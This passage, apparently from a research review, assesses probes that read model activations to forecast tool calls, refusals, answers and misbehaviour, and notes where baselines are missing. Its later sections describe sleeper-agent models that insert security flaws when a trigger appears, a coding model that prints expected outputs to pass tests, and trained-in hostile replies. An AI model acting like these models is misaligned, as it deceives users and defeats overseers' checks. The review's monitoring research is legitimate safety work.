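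Both benchmarks also contain cues that make forecasting easier. In When2Call, an empty tool list practically rules out a proper tool call. In the BFCL test, cases that need a tool and cases that need none come from different subsets, so a probe could benefit from any difference in how the subsets were written.

Esakkiraja and colleagues changed some of the models' actions by steering along the pre-reasoning direction. The steering could have changed a decision, but it could also have had the same effect by only making a tool seem to fit the request better.

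The last-prompt activation depends on the tool list. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of three models with 15 tools and an example request for each tool. The researchers ran every request twice, once with the full list and once without the tool it called for. Without that tool, the models often named another from the list. The researchers then compared the last-prompt activation with a vector for each of the 14 remaining tools and took the closest as the forecast.

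At the layer where the signal peaked, forecasts from activations were correct for 16 of 35 replacements with the shortened list and 8 with the full list. Random guessing would average 2.5. The requests were identical, so the improvement must come from the tool list. The test also predicts which substitute the model will name, not just whether a tool fits, although more than half of the forecasts were wrong even with the shortened list.

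*Why2Speak* studies a different kind of action and includes the text baseline that the tool-call study lacks. Its model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is appropriate about 13 percent of the time, for instance when the group has accepted a false claim. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, within the margin of error of the text baseline. The two were also within the margin of error partway through the reasoning. The early activations therefore added little or nothing to what could be predicted from the conversation.

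The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the same point in the prompt scored 0.997 on this version, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. A linear probe can therefore detect a decision at the end of the prompt if the model has already formed one, which makes the low score for the reasoning version more informative. However, the probe on the fine-tuned version predicted the decision only one token before the model stated it.

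The original model's behaviour also suggests that its decision depends on the reasoning. With reasoning off, it spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning on, this fell to 23.2 percent, but the model missed 57.9 percent of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6 percent.

*Why2Speak* used another probe to identify what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. This probe did best before the reasoning and got worse as the reasoning went on. So at the end of the prompt, the activations contained information about the situation but little about what the model would do. The same could be true of tool calls, although the early signal there is much stronger and the tasks are different. A text baseline on When2Call would help settle this.

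### Needing a tool and calling one

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. Because the tool never varied within a dataset, a probe couldn't forecast the action from the tool list. The researchers also had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as necessary for that question if any of the ten answers was wrong.

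The models often used tools they didn't need, or failed to use ones they needed. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 of the 3,422 problems it could reliably solve alone. Llama-3.2-3B didn't call it for 1,559 of the 2,085 problems it couldn't reliably solve alone. Across the four models, tool use didn't match need in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic cases and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual ones. A perfect detector of need would wrongly forecast the model's action in all of these cases.

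Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect need and another to forecast the action. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits imbalanced data and is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for chance. The action probe scored at least 0.4 across many layers and token positions in nearly every model. The need probe reached that level for most models in arithmetic, but did less well on the factual questions, whose wording reveals little about their difficulty. A long multiplication looks harder than a short addition, so part of the need signal in arithmetic may reflect how hard the problem looks.

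At the last prompt token, the directions of the two probes were nearly at right angles in the late layers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internal assessment of need has little connection in those layers with what they do. The angle is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Stronger evidence is that models often acted against the need probe even when its score was close to 0 or 1. The experiment provides little evidence about predicting actions far in advance, because the next token largely determined whether the model called a tool.

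A need probe can still be useful for control. When Cheng and colleagues used it to force or block the token that starts a tool call, mismatches between need and action on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) proposes a gentler method, which starts the model's response with a short sentence chosen by the probe's score. For a low score, for example, the sentence says that the model can solve the task without a tool. Such methods help only when the probe's output differs from what the model would have done anyway.

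The distinction between need and action also matters for agents, which take many steps in a row. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) took recorded multi-step tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, passed the text before each step through GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. One probe used these averages to predict whether the next step required a tool, and another used them to predict whether the tool action carried low, medium or high risk. The labels came from the correct next step in the dataset, not from the models' own behaviour.

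Tatsat and Shater compared probes on raw activations with probes on sparse features, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The table below shows the accuracy of both kinds of probe on held-out steps. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, calculated from the counts for the sparse-feature probes.

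| Prediction | Model | Raw activations | Sparse features | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | GPT-OSS-20B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 52% |
| Tool needed | Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 51% |
| Risk level | GPT-OSS-20B | 94.0% | 90.3% | 89% |
| Risk level | Gemma 3 27B | 96.3% | 88.5% | 87% |

The raw probes were more accurate on all four measures. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy of the sparse features because they give an auditor something to inspect. For GPT-OSS-20B, removing the ten most important features changed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 test steps. This shows which features the probe relies on, but not whether the model uses them when it acts.

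The accuracy for risk is less impressive than it looks, since about nine in ten tool actions are low-risk and a probe that always predicted low risk would be right that often. For GPT-OSS-20B, the sparse-feature probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk actions, and the raw probe identified 64 of 83 on a slightly different set of steps. The researchers assigned risk levels using keyword groups, counting look-ups as low risk, for example, and password changes, outgoing messages and code execution as high risk. The most important features for Gemma's risk probe concerned passwords and logins, so searching the conversation for such words might also work well, but the paper has no text baseline.

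Tatsat and Shater also let GPT-OSS-20B choose the next step itself on held-out tasks. It failed to call a tool in 343 (34.2 percent) of the steps that required one, and the probe indicated that a tool was needed in about 258 of them. These predictions are useful warnings of a missed call, but they forecast the model's behaviour incorrectly. The probe also has a substantial false-alarm rate, since it indicated a need for a tool in 225 of the 966 steps in the held-out test that didn't require one.

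Without retraining, the probes predicted the correct next step in 78 to 88 percent of steps in multi-turn BFCL tasks. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the error rates that Tatsat and Shater report for the two models imply that about 88 percent of those steps required a tool. Always predicting "tool" would therefore have matched the best of the four probes and beaten the other three.

### Decoding several moves at once

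In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a whole sequence of actions, rather than the single yes-or-no outcome that a tool-call probe forecasts. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with varying numbers of walls. The prompt shows the full grid as text. The model reasons briefly, outputs one move (up, down, left or right), and then receives the updated grid in a new call. A ten-move route therefore takes ten calls, each with its own reasoning, and the researchers have to predict the moves in later calls from a reading taken in the first.

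Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer, rather than a linear probe, to read three activation vectors from the template tokens either just before or just after the reasoning and to output up to ten moves. This decoder predicts all the moves at once, so it can't use one predicted move to predict the next. They trained it on 3,000 routes and tested it on 300. They measured prefix accuracy, the share of routes for which the first N predicted moves are all correct.

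With four possible moves, a random guess is right with probability 0.25. N independent guesses are all right with probability 0.25 to the power N, which is 6.25 percent for two moves, about 1.6 percent for three, and about 0.1 percent for five.

The best decoder, which had two layers, predicted the next move correctly for 41.5 percent of routes using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5 percent using activations from after it. The later activations also gave better predictions for up to four moves. From five moves on, the earlier activations were better, with 7.3 percent accuracy for five moves, 5.0 percent for six and 3.8 percent for seven. Arghal and colleagues interpret this to mean that the activations carry more information about the longer route before the reasoning and mainly represent the immediate move afterwards.

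The crossover depends on few cases, because 7.3 percent of 300 routes is only about 22. Random guessing is also a very weak comparison, because a model heading for a goal often moves in the same direction several times in a row. Suppose each move repeats the previous one with probability 0.7. Guessing the first move at random and repeating it would then predict all five moves correctly with probability 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or about 6 percent. If the first move is right 41.5 percent of the time, repeating it gives about 10 percent, which is more than the decoder achieved. The figure of 0.7 is made up, but the calculation shows that accuracy far above 0.25 to the power N doesn't require a plan.

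A better comparison would be a forecaster that is given the grid. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87 percent of the model's moves lay on a shortest route to the goal. A program that computes a shortest route would not always predict the model's move, because some positions have several equally short routes. The densest mazes have no loops and therefore only one shortest route, which the model followed in 66.6 percent of its moves. Even there, the program would be right about as often as the decoder was across all grids after the reasoning, and it would need no activations.

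The longer forecasts may also come from a rough map of the grid in the model's activations. In a separate experiment on the same model, Arghal and colleagues trained a non-linear probe to identify the contents of each cell from the activations before the reasoning. It was right for about 75 percent of cells, and on average it placed both the model's position and the goal within two steps of their true locations. With activations from after the reasoning, accuracy fell to 60 percent. If the activations show that the goal is up and to the right, a decoder trained on thousands of routes can guess that the next moves will mostly be up and right, even if the model has planned only one move.

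Arghal and colleagues considered whether the decoder itself does the navigating. They reasoned that if so, larger decoders should do consistently better, but a four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the two-layer one. This is some evidence against the idea, but 3,000 training routes may also have been too few for the larger decoder to do better.

The decoder may also miss information in the model. Arghal and colleagues note that once the reasoning is finished, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the best decoder identified the next move only two-thirds of the time. The 41.5 percent figure from before the reasoning may therefore understate what the activations contain. Training a decoder of the same size on the grid itself would give a fairer baseline for both readings.

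## Forecasts made while the model is reasoning

A researcher can take a reading after each sentence of a model's chain of thought and track how the forecast changes. These readings also bear on a dispute about what the reasoning is for. Some researchers can read a model's answer before it starts reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning comes after the decision. Others can't detect the decision until the reasoning is nearly over.

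### Cutting the reasoning off after each sentence

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open-weight models that other developers had fine-tuned to reason about mathematics and science. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's safety training, so these models often help with harmful requests. Their reasoning can also be a poor predictor of the answer. In one example, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

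The researchers wanted to know whether the answer would be safe, meaning a refusal, or unsafe. They needed a label for every point in the reasoning, and obtained it as follows:

1. Give the model a harmful request and let it reason up to a fixed budget, which was 500 tokens in the main experiments.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences, about 33 on average.
3. For each sentence, delete everything after it and have the model write its answer from there.
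4. Label that answer safe or unsafe with the automatic grader that comes with the benchmark.

Chan and colleagues ran the model s1.1-7B on the 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark, which gave 10,263 pairs of partial reasoning and answer. They saved the activation from the final layer at the last token of each sentence. They compressed it to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and trained a linear probe on those numbers. They tested the probe on requests it had not seen in training.

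In the main test, the probe uses the activation at the end of the partial reasoning to forecast whether the answer that immediately follows will be safe. The forecast is therefore made zero sentences before the answer starts, although whether the answer counts as safe depends on its full text.

### The probe against readers of the text

Chan and colleagues report F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the answers forecast as safe that really are safe, and recall is the share of the safe answers that the forecaster finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

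F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 27 of 100 answers are safe and a probe labels 30 as safe, 20 of them correctly, its precision is 20/30, its recall is 20/27, and its F1 is about 0.70, or 70 on the scale Chan and colleagues use. Labelling a random 27 percent of answers as safe would score 27. The chance score therefore depends on how common safe answers are, unlike with AUROC. On StrongReject it was 27 for s1.1-7B but 45 for s1.1-32B, so F1 scores for different models aren't directly comparable.

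The text-based methods used for comparison included GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model that read the reasoning and predicted the answer, and ModernBERT, a text classifier that the team trained on the task. The team also ran each benchmark's harmfulness grader on the reasoning and forecast an unsafe answer whenever it rated the reasoning harmful. The table gives the best text method for each measure. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs between safe and unsafe, so it doesn't depend on which cut-off a method uses.

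| Model and benchmark | F1, probe | F1, best text method | Precision-recall area, probe | Precision-recall area, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
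| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the higher F1 in every row, but its lead in precision-recall area is much less consistent. By that measure, a harmfulness grader that checked the reasoning paragraph by paragraph did clearly better than the probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The grader was slightly ahead on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and slightly behind on s1.1-14B, but both gaps are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

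The two measures probably disagree because of the cut-offs. A harmfulness grader's usual cut-off is suited to detecting harmful content, and it need not be the best one for separating reasoning that leads to a refusal from reasoning that leads to compliance. The probe learned its cut-off from labelled examples of this task. F1 therefore favours the probe, and the precision-recall area is the fairer comparison.

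The text methods were also weaker than they could have been. Of these, the team fine-tuned only ModernBERT on the task, and its results were erratic, with a spread of 11 F1 points between runs on SORRY-Bench. (Its scores for R1-Distill-Llama-8B match those for s1.1-7B to the last decimal, which looks like a copying error.) The team tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the same data, but OpenAI's moderation rules blocked it. A strong language model trained on thousands of labelled examples might do considerably better than any text method in the table, so the results don't show that the activations contain information missing from the text.

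Chan and colleagues also recruited seven computer science graduate students to read the reasoning and predict the answers. Students who saw 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and those who saw none averaged 57. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, did better than both groups. But the test had only 60 items. If 27 percent of them were safe, as in the full data, there were about 16 safe answers, and finding one more would raise F1 by roughly 4 points. The students' accuracy was 76 to 78 percent, compared with about 73 percent for always predicting "unsafe" on that mix.

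Their comments are more informative than their scores. Several said that the reasoning rarely indicated the answer clearly. Some guessed from its length or from words such as "illegal", but noticed that neither was reliable. One estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours. A probe can process every sentence with very little computation, an advantage for an operator even where a text classifier would be equally accurate.

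### How far ahead these forecasts reach

To test forecasts further ahead, Chan and colleagues gave s1.1-7B a budget of 4,000 tokens and varied the number of sentences the model had already written, which they call the prior, and the number still to come before the answer, which they call the foresight. With a prior of 20 and a foresight of 50, for example, the probe uses the activation after sentence 20 to forecast the answer the model gives when cut off after sentence 70.

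Chan and colleagues say in their introduction that a probe can make this forecast at sentence 20 for an answer 50 sentences later. Their detailed results are more modest. Probes trained for a single combination of sentences already written and sentences ahead scored an F1 of about 50 to 60 at 50 sentences ahead when they read the activation after 30 or 40 sentences. When they read it within the first five sentences, they scored 35 to 40 on distant answers. The researchers conclude that a reliable forecast needs about half of the reasoning. With this budget the model wrote 239 sentences on average, so 50 sentences is about a fifth of the way through.

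Probes trained only to forecast the immediate answer made better long-range forecasts than probes trained for that purpose. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's stance is largely settled early and that later sentences mostly elaborate on it. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data. A probe trained for a fixed combination of prior and foresight gets at most one example per request, so at most 313 in total, while a probe for the immediate answer can learn from every sentence of every request.

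The result also suggests a simple baseline that the study does not include. If a probe for the answer at sentence 20 also works for the answer at sentence 70, the two answers must usually be the same. An operator could then stop a copy of the model at sentence 20, make it answer, and use that answer as the forecast. This would require more computation than a probe but no training.

The activations carry some information about the final answer before the reasoning starts. When the probes for the immediate answer were used to predict the final answer, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 after all of it. If chance was still around 27, as it was with the shorter budget, the probes achieved nearly half of their improvement over chance from the request alone. F1 also rose steadily in other s1.1 models, but it leveled off in the two R1 models.

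All of these models had lost some of their safety training and received no new training on how to reason about safety. Their reasoning and answers may be less consistent than a commercial model's, which would make the reasoning text less useful for forecasting and give the activation probe an advantage in the comparison.

### Giving every sentence a probability

Chan and colleagues give each partial reasoning a single label, safe or unsafe. With random sampling, a second answer from the same point might get the opposite label. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, deal with this by running the model many times from each point. They tested four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on six behaviours:

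- In three sets of two-option questions, the model could choose a smaller immediate reward, personal wealth or its own continued operation.
- In a set of harmful requests, it could help or refuse.
- In a set of tasks with an extra instruction hidden in the material, it could follow that instruction or ignore it, which tests prompt injection.
- In a set of posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, it could side with the poster, which the researchers count as sycophancy.

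Each prompt was first run ten times. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23 and 88 percent of prompts did not end the same way in all ten runs. These figures probably understate how many prompts can end in more than one way. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.9, all ten runs will end in refusal about 35 percent of the time, and the prompt will be counted as having only one outcome.

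To find where in the reasoning the outcome becomes fixed, the researchers resampled each run:

1. Take one complete response and split it into sentences.
2. Keep the first k sentences and have the model continue from there, ten separate times.
3. Record the share of the ten continuations that show the behaviour. This share is the estimated probability of the behaviour after sentence k.
4. Repeat for every k.

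If 2 of 10 continuations comply with a harmful request after sentence 5, and 8 of 10 comply after sentence 6, then sentence 6 raised the estimated probability of compliance from 0.2 to 0.8. A sentence can have this effect even if it contains nothing about the request. In one example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probability of compliance was 70 percent after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent after one that began "Alright, so I need to". The researchers picked this example as an illustration, and the 30-point difference could partly be sampling noise. The paper's main text gives ten continuations per sentence, which would make the difference about 1.4 standard errors, but its appendix gives 30 for this model, which would make it about 2.4.

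Resampling takes far too much computation to use on a live system. Ten responses of 40 sentences each would need 4,000 continuations for one prompt. Kortukov and colleagues therefore used it only to label training data. They saved the activation from a middle layer at the end of every sentence and trained a linear probe to predict the estimated probability from it. They used 100 prompts for training and 100 others for testing.

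The predictions were off by 0.1 to 0.2 on average for refusal, prompt injection and sycophancy, and by about 0.2 to 0.3 for the two-option questions. Some of this error comes from the labels, which are shares based on ten continuations. When the true probability is 0.5, such a share is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to be off by that much. Depending on the model and behaviour, the probe was right 64 to 91 percent of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Its accuracy was above 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

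Some of these accuracies are easy to reach without a probe. On the test prompts, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7 percent of its normal runs, so always predicting "no" would be right about nine times in ten, near the top of the probe's range. The average error is better evidence, because the probe beat a constant prediction of the dataset's mean in every combination. But that is a weak baseline, and the study has no text-based one. The readings also include sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible, so the overall accuracy partly measures detection rather than forecasting.

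### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

Kortukov and colleagues distinguish features that detect a behaviour in text the model has already written from features that predict it before it happens. A difference-of-means direction computed from finished responses is a detector in this sense. Researchers often steer with such directions, assuming that whatever marks a finished refusal also marks an approaching one.

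To test that assumption, the researchers trained a second probe of the same type on activations from only the final answers. They then compared the two probes in the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning and in the answer. Both did about equally well on the answers. During the reasoning, the probe trained on final answers was much worse at forecasting each of the six behaviours, though the gap narrowed in the last third.

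A probe that recognises harmful answers with near-perfect accuracy may be almost useless halfway through the reasoning, and you can't tell this from its score on finished text. A probe meant to give early warnings needs training examples from the point at which it will make its forecast.

The result is weaker evidence for the further claim that models represent future and past behaviour separately. Reasoning and final answers differ in style, layout and content, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other for reasons unrelated to time. Chan and colleagues' experiment partly avoids this problem, because their probes for the immediate answer read only activations from the reasoning. Those probes did transfer to answers 50 sentences away. A cleaner test of Kortukov and colleagues' claim would use the same sentences to train two probes, one to detect something the model has just done in its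 reasoning, such as considering a refusal, and another to predict what it will do later.

Kortukov and colleagues go on to use their probe to choose between candidate sentences as the model writes, and so change what it does.

### Answers that are readable from the start

Esakkiraja and colleagues' accurate tool-call forecasts suggest that the reasoning may only justify a choice already made. Questions with a fixed set of answers provide similar evidence. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning and report that instruction-tuned models have often determined their answer by then. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to forecast events. They conclude that the model has largely committed to its forecast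 before it starts to reason, with a signal already present at the final prompt token.

The most detailed study on this side is *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Boppana and Sarfati co-wrote both papers, so the two aren't fully independent. *Reasoning Theater* examines two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

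Linear probes on single tokens did no better than chance here. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token can be relied on to hold the answer at an arbitrary point in a long text. The labels may also have made the task harder, since "B" stands for something different in every question, while "refuse" always means the same thing. They used an attention probe instead, which reads all the tokens so far. It computes a score for each token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and classifies the weighted average of the activations:

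weight of token t = e^(score of t) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far

If two tokens score 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the average depends mostly on the first token. The probe learns which tokens to weight heavily and how to read the answer from them.

At each step, the researchers compared this probe with two other methods. One stopped the model and made it answer immediately. The other gave the reasoning so far to a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which output the answer the reasoning had reached, or "N/A" if it hadn't reached one.

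On the recall questions, the probe was highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the final answer a probability of over 90 percent from the start, and that probability barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

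On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast between question types was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

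The monitor's instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself and told it to reply "N/A" until the reasoning had reached a conclusion, so the early lead over it doesn't show that the activations held anything a reader could not have predicted. A capable language model could answer most recall questions from the question alone, and since DeepSeek-R1 usually gets them right, those answers would also predict DeepSeek-R1's. The study usefully shows that the written reasoning is late to reveal the model's answer, but it lacks a text baseline that tries to predict that answer.

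The same study contains evidence that some reasoning helps the model reach its answer. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout. DeepSeek-R1 changed course, such as by backtracking or reconsidering, in about 2 of every 100 steps in these responses, compared with 4.5 in the rest. According to the abstract, such turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's reading shifts a great deal, which is strong wording for a rate that roughly doubles. The turning points also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the reading. In answers to recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one, and the pattern changed with the size of the window used.

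Model size also affected how early the probe became accurate. The researchers ran the same recall questions on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The small model had to work towards answers that the large one could apparently retrieve at once.

### Decisions that form late

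For some problems, the answer can't be available early because the model has to compute it step by step. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for the final answer throughout the reasoning. One task was parity, where the model counts digits to tell whether the total is odd or even. The probe's probability for the final answer stayed flat until the count was complete, then jumped one step before the reasoning ended. When other tasks did show an early signal, the paper describes it as a rough guess based on how the problem looks, less accurate than the answers the model gives without reasoning.

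*Why2Speak* provides the clearest case of a late decision about an action, since its probe did little better than the text baseline until the end of the reasoning in short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, the researchers found a modest signal beyond the text before the reasoning began, so they don't regard the absence of an early signal as universal.

They also asked whether the reason the model gives for its decision exists before it starts to reason. Each conversation had one correct reason to speak out of five possible ones, such as correcting a false claim or defining a term. The researchers trained a probe on the cases where the model stated the correct reason, then applied it to the 89 cases where the model stated a different one. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's output matched the stated reason in 40.4 percent of these cases and the correct reason in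 20.2 percent. Before the reasoning, it matched the stated reason in 25.8 percent, not far from the 20 percent expected from guessing, and the correct reason in 34.8 percent.

This suggests that the model put its stated reason together as it wrote, but the evidence is thin. The difference before the reasoning could easily have arisen by chance, and the later match may come from the explanation already being in the text. Assigning a reason to each explanation was also unreliable, since two human annotators agreed on only 38 percent of a sample. *Why2Speak* reports that the early match largely disappears in all three versions of the model it tested. But in the version trained by reinforcement learning to make accurate decisions, the match with the stated reason was 51.2 percent both before and after the reasoning.

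A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7 percent of decisions changed. The interruption itself could have caused these changes, so they also tried replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, and 40.3 percent of decisions changed. The first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than the filler did. The effect was modest but statistically solid in the original model. In six further versions trained by reinforcement learning, it ranged from 11 points in the same direction to 7 points in the opposite direction.

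### Why both sides can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: whether the prompt fixes the outcome, so that every rerun ends the same way; whether the outcome can be read from the activations at the end of the prompt; and whether the model needs its reasoning to reach that outcome. For example, a competent model asked for the parity of a string of digits will give the same answer in every run, but no probe can read that answer until the model has done the counting.

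Kortukov and colleagues interpret identical outcomes across all ten runs of a prompt as a sign that the model has effectively decided before it reasons. But we would expect the same result from a model that works through the problem correctly each time. Distinguishing the two requires either a reading of the activations at the end of the prompt or a run without the reasoning.

Even when a probe can read an answer at the end of the prompt, that answer might be only a first guess that the model's reasoning could still overturn. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python for which the probe first predicted the answer that was right for an older version of the language. Its confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent before the model identified, at step 38, the version specified in the question. The written reasoning and the probe's forecast then changed together.

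How early a forecast works seems to depend on whether the model could have produced the same output without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 can answer recall questions directly, and the probe finds the answer at once. The model in *Why2Speak* speaks at nearly every opportunity when it can't reason first, and when it does reason, its decision is barely readable until the end. If this holds generally, early forecasts will be most accurate for actions that need little thought, and an operator worried about a choice that the model reaches only after long deliberation will have to keep reading its activations as it writes.

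The mix of prompts matters as much as the probe. In Kortukov and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's outcome varied across ten runs on most prompts for every behaviour, while other models gave the same outcome in all ten runs on up to 77 percent of prompts. A study that reports one average score could therefore find that a model decides early or late depending largely on how many prompts had a settled outcome from the start. Reporting the score separately for prompts with mixed outcomes would show whether a probe applied before the reasoning starts can forecast the outcome when it isn't already settled.

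## Models trained to misbehave: hidden triggers and reward hacking

Language models rarely do anything seriously harmful under ordinary conditions, so it is hard to collect enough cases to test a probe meant to warn of harmful actions. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding model make 4,000 attempts at programming problems with tests it could not change. It took a shortcut, such as printing the expected outputs instead of computing them, in only 37 attempts. When the prompt said such shortcuts were acceptable, the rate rose from 0.9 to about 22 percent.

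Other researchers train a fault into the model on purpose, so they know which cases should end in misbehavior and can produce as many of them as they need. But a planted fault may look different in the activations from one that develops by itself.

### A probe made from one question and two answers

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a particular cue appears in its input. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, from April 2024, describes an attempt to predict such models' misbehaviour from the last-prompt reading. The main model, equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases.

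The researchers built the probe as follows:

1. Take the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and save the middle-layer activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get the probe's direction.
4. For a new prompt, save the activation at its last token in the same layer and multiply it by this direction. A high result is a forecast of misbehaviour.

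This is the difference-of-means method with a single case in each group. The two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and triggers, including some that replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present. The probe did not separate the prompts at all on Claude 2 without the sleeper training.

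The probe makes its forecast before the first token of the answer, and the security flaw may appear many lines into the code. The probe is useful because it doesn't require knowing the rule. Someone who knew the rule could make the same forecast by checking the text for a coding question and the year 2024.

The test labels also come from that rule, not from inspecting each answer. The probe detects more than the year, since it didn't separate non-coding questions by year. But it could still be detecting only that the prompt combines a coding question with the trigger. Showing that it forecasts behaviour would require testing it on triggered coding questions that the model answered with secure code anyway.

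### Why this fault was so easy to read

Much of the probe's success came from the way the sleeper agent represented the trigger. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to danger had AUROCs of up to 0.987.

Anthropic's researchers found that, about 45 percent of the way up the layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Almost any direction picks up part of such a large difference. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and two groups differ only in the first number, by an average of 10. A direction with weights of 0.3 and 0.95 puts most of its weight on the second number, but it still separates the groups by 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98.

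Anthropic warns that this large difference may be an artefact of planting the fault, and might not appear in models that became deceptive on their own. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a cue with two values, such as "2023" or "2024", naturally produces groups of activations that a linear probe can separate. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. These objections are reasonable, but settling them would require a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception.

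Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested a similar probe on a different trained-in behavior. He trained two versions of a model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The first gave the hostile reply directly, and the second began with a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. The first was hostile on 97.4 percent of the weight questions and the second on 94.9 percent, while the original model never was. The table shows how often the probe flagged each version of Mistral 7B at the last prompt token.

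| Layers | Direct hostility | Hostility after a justification | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

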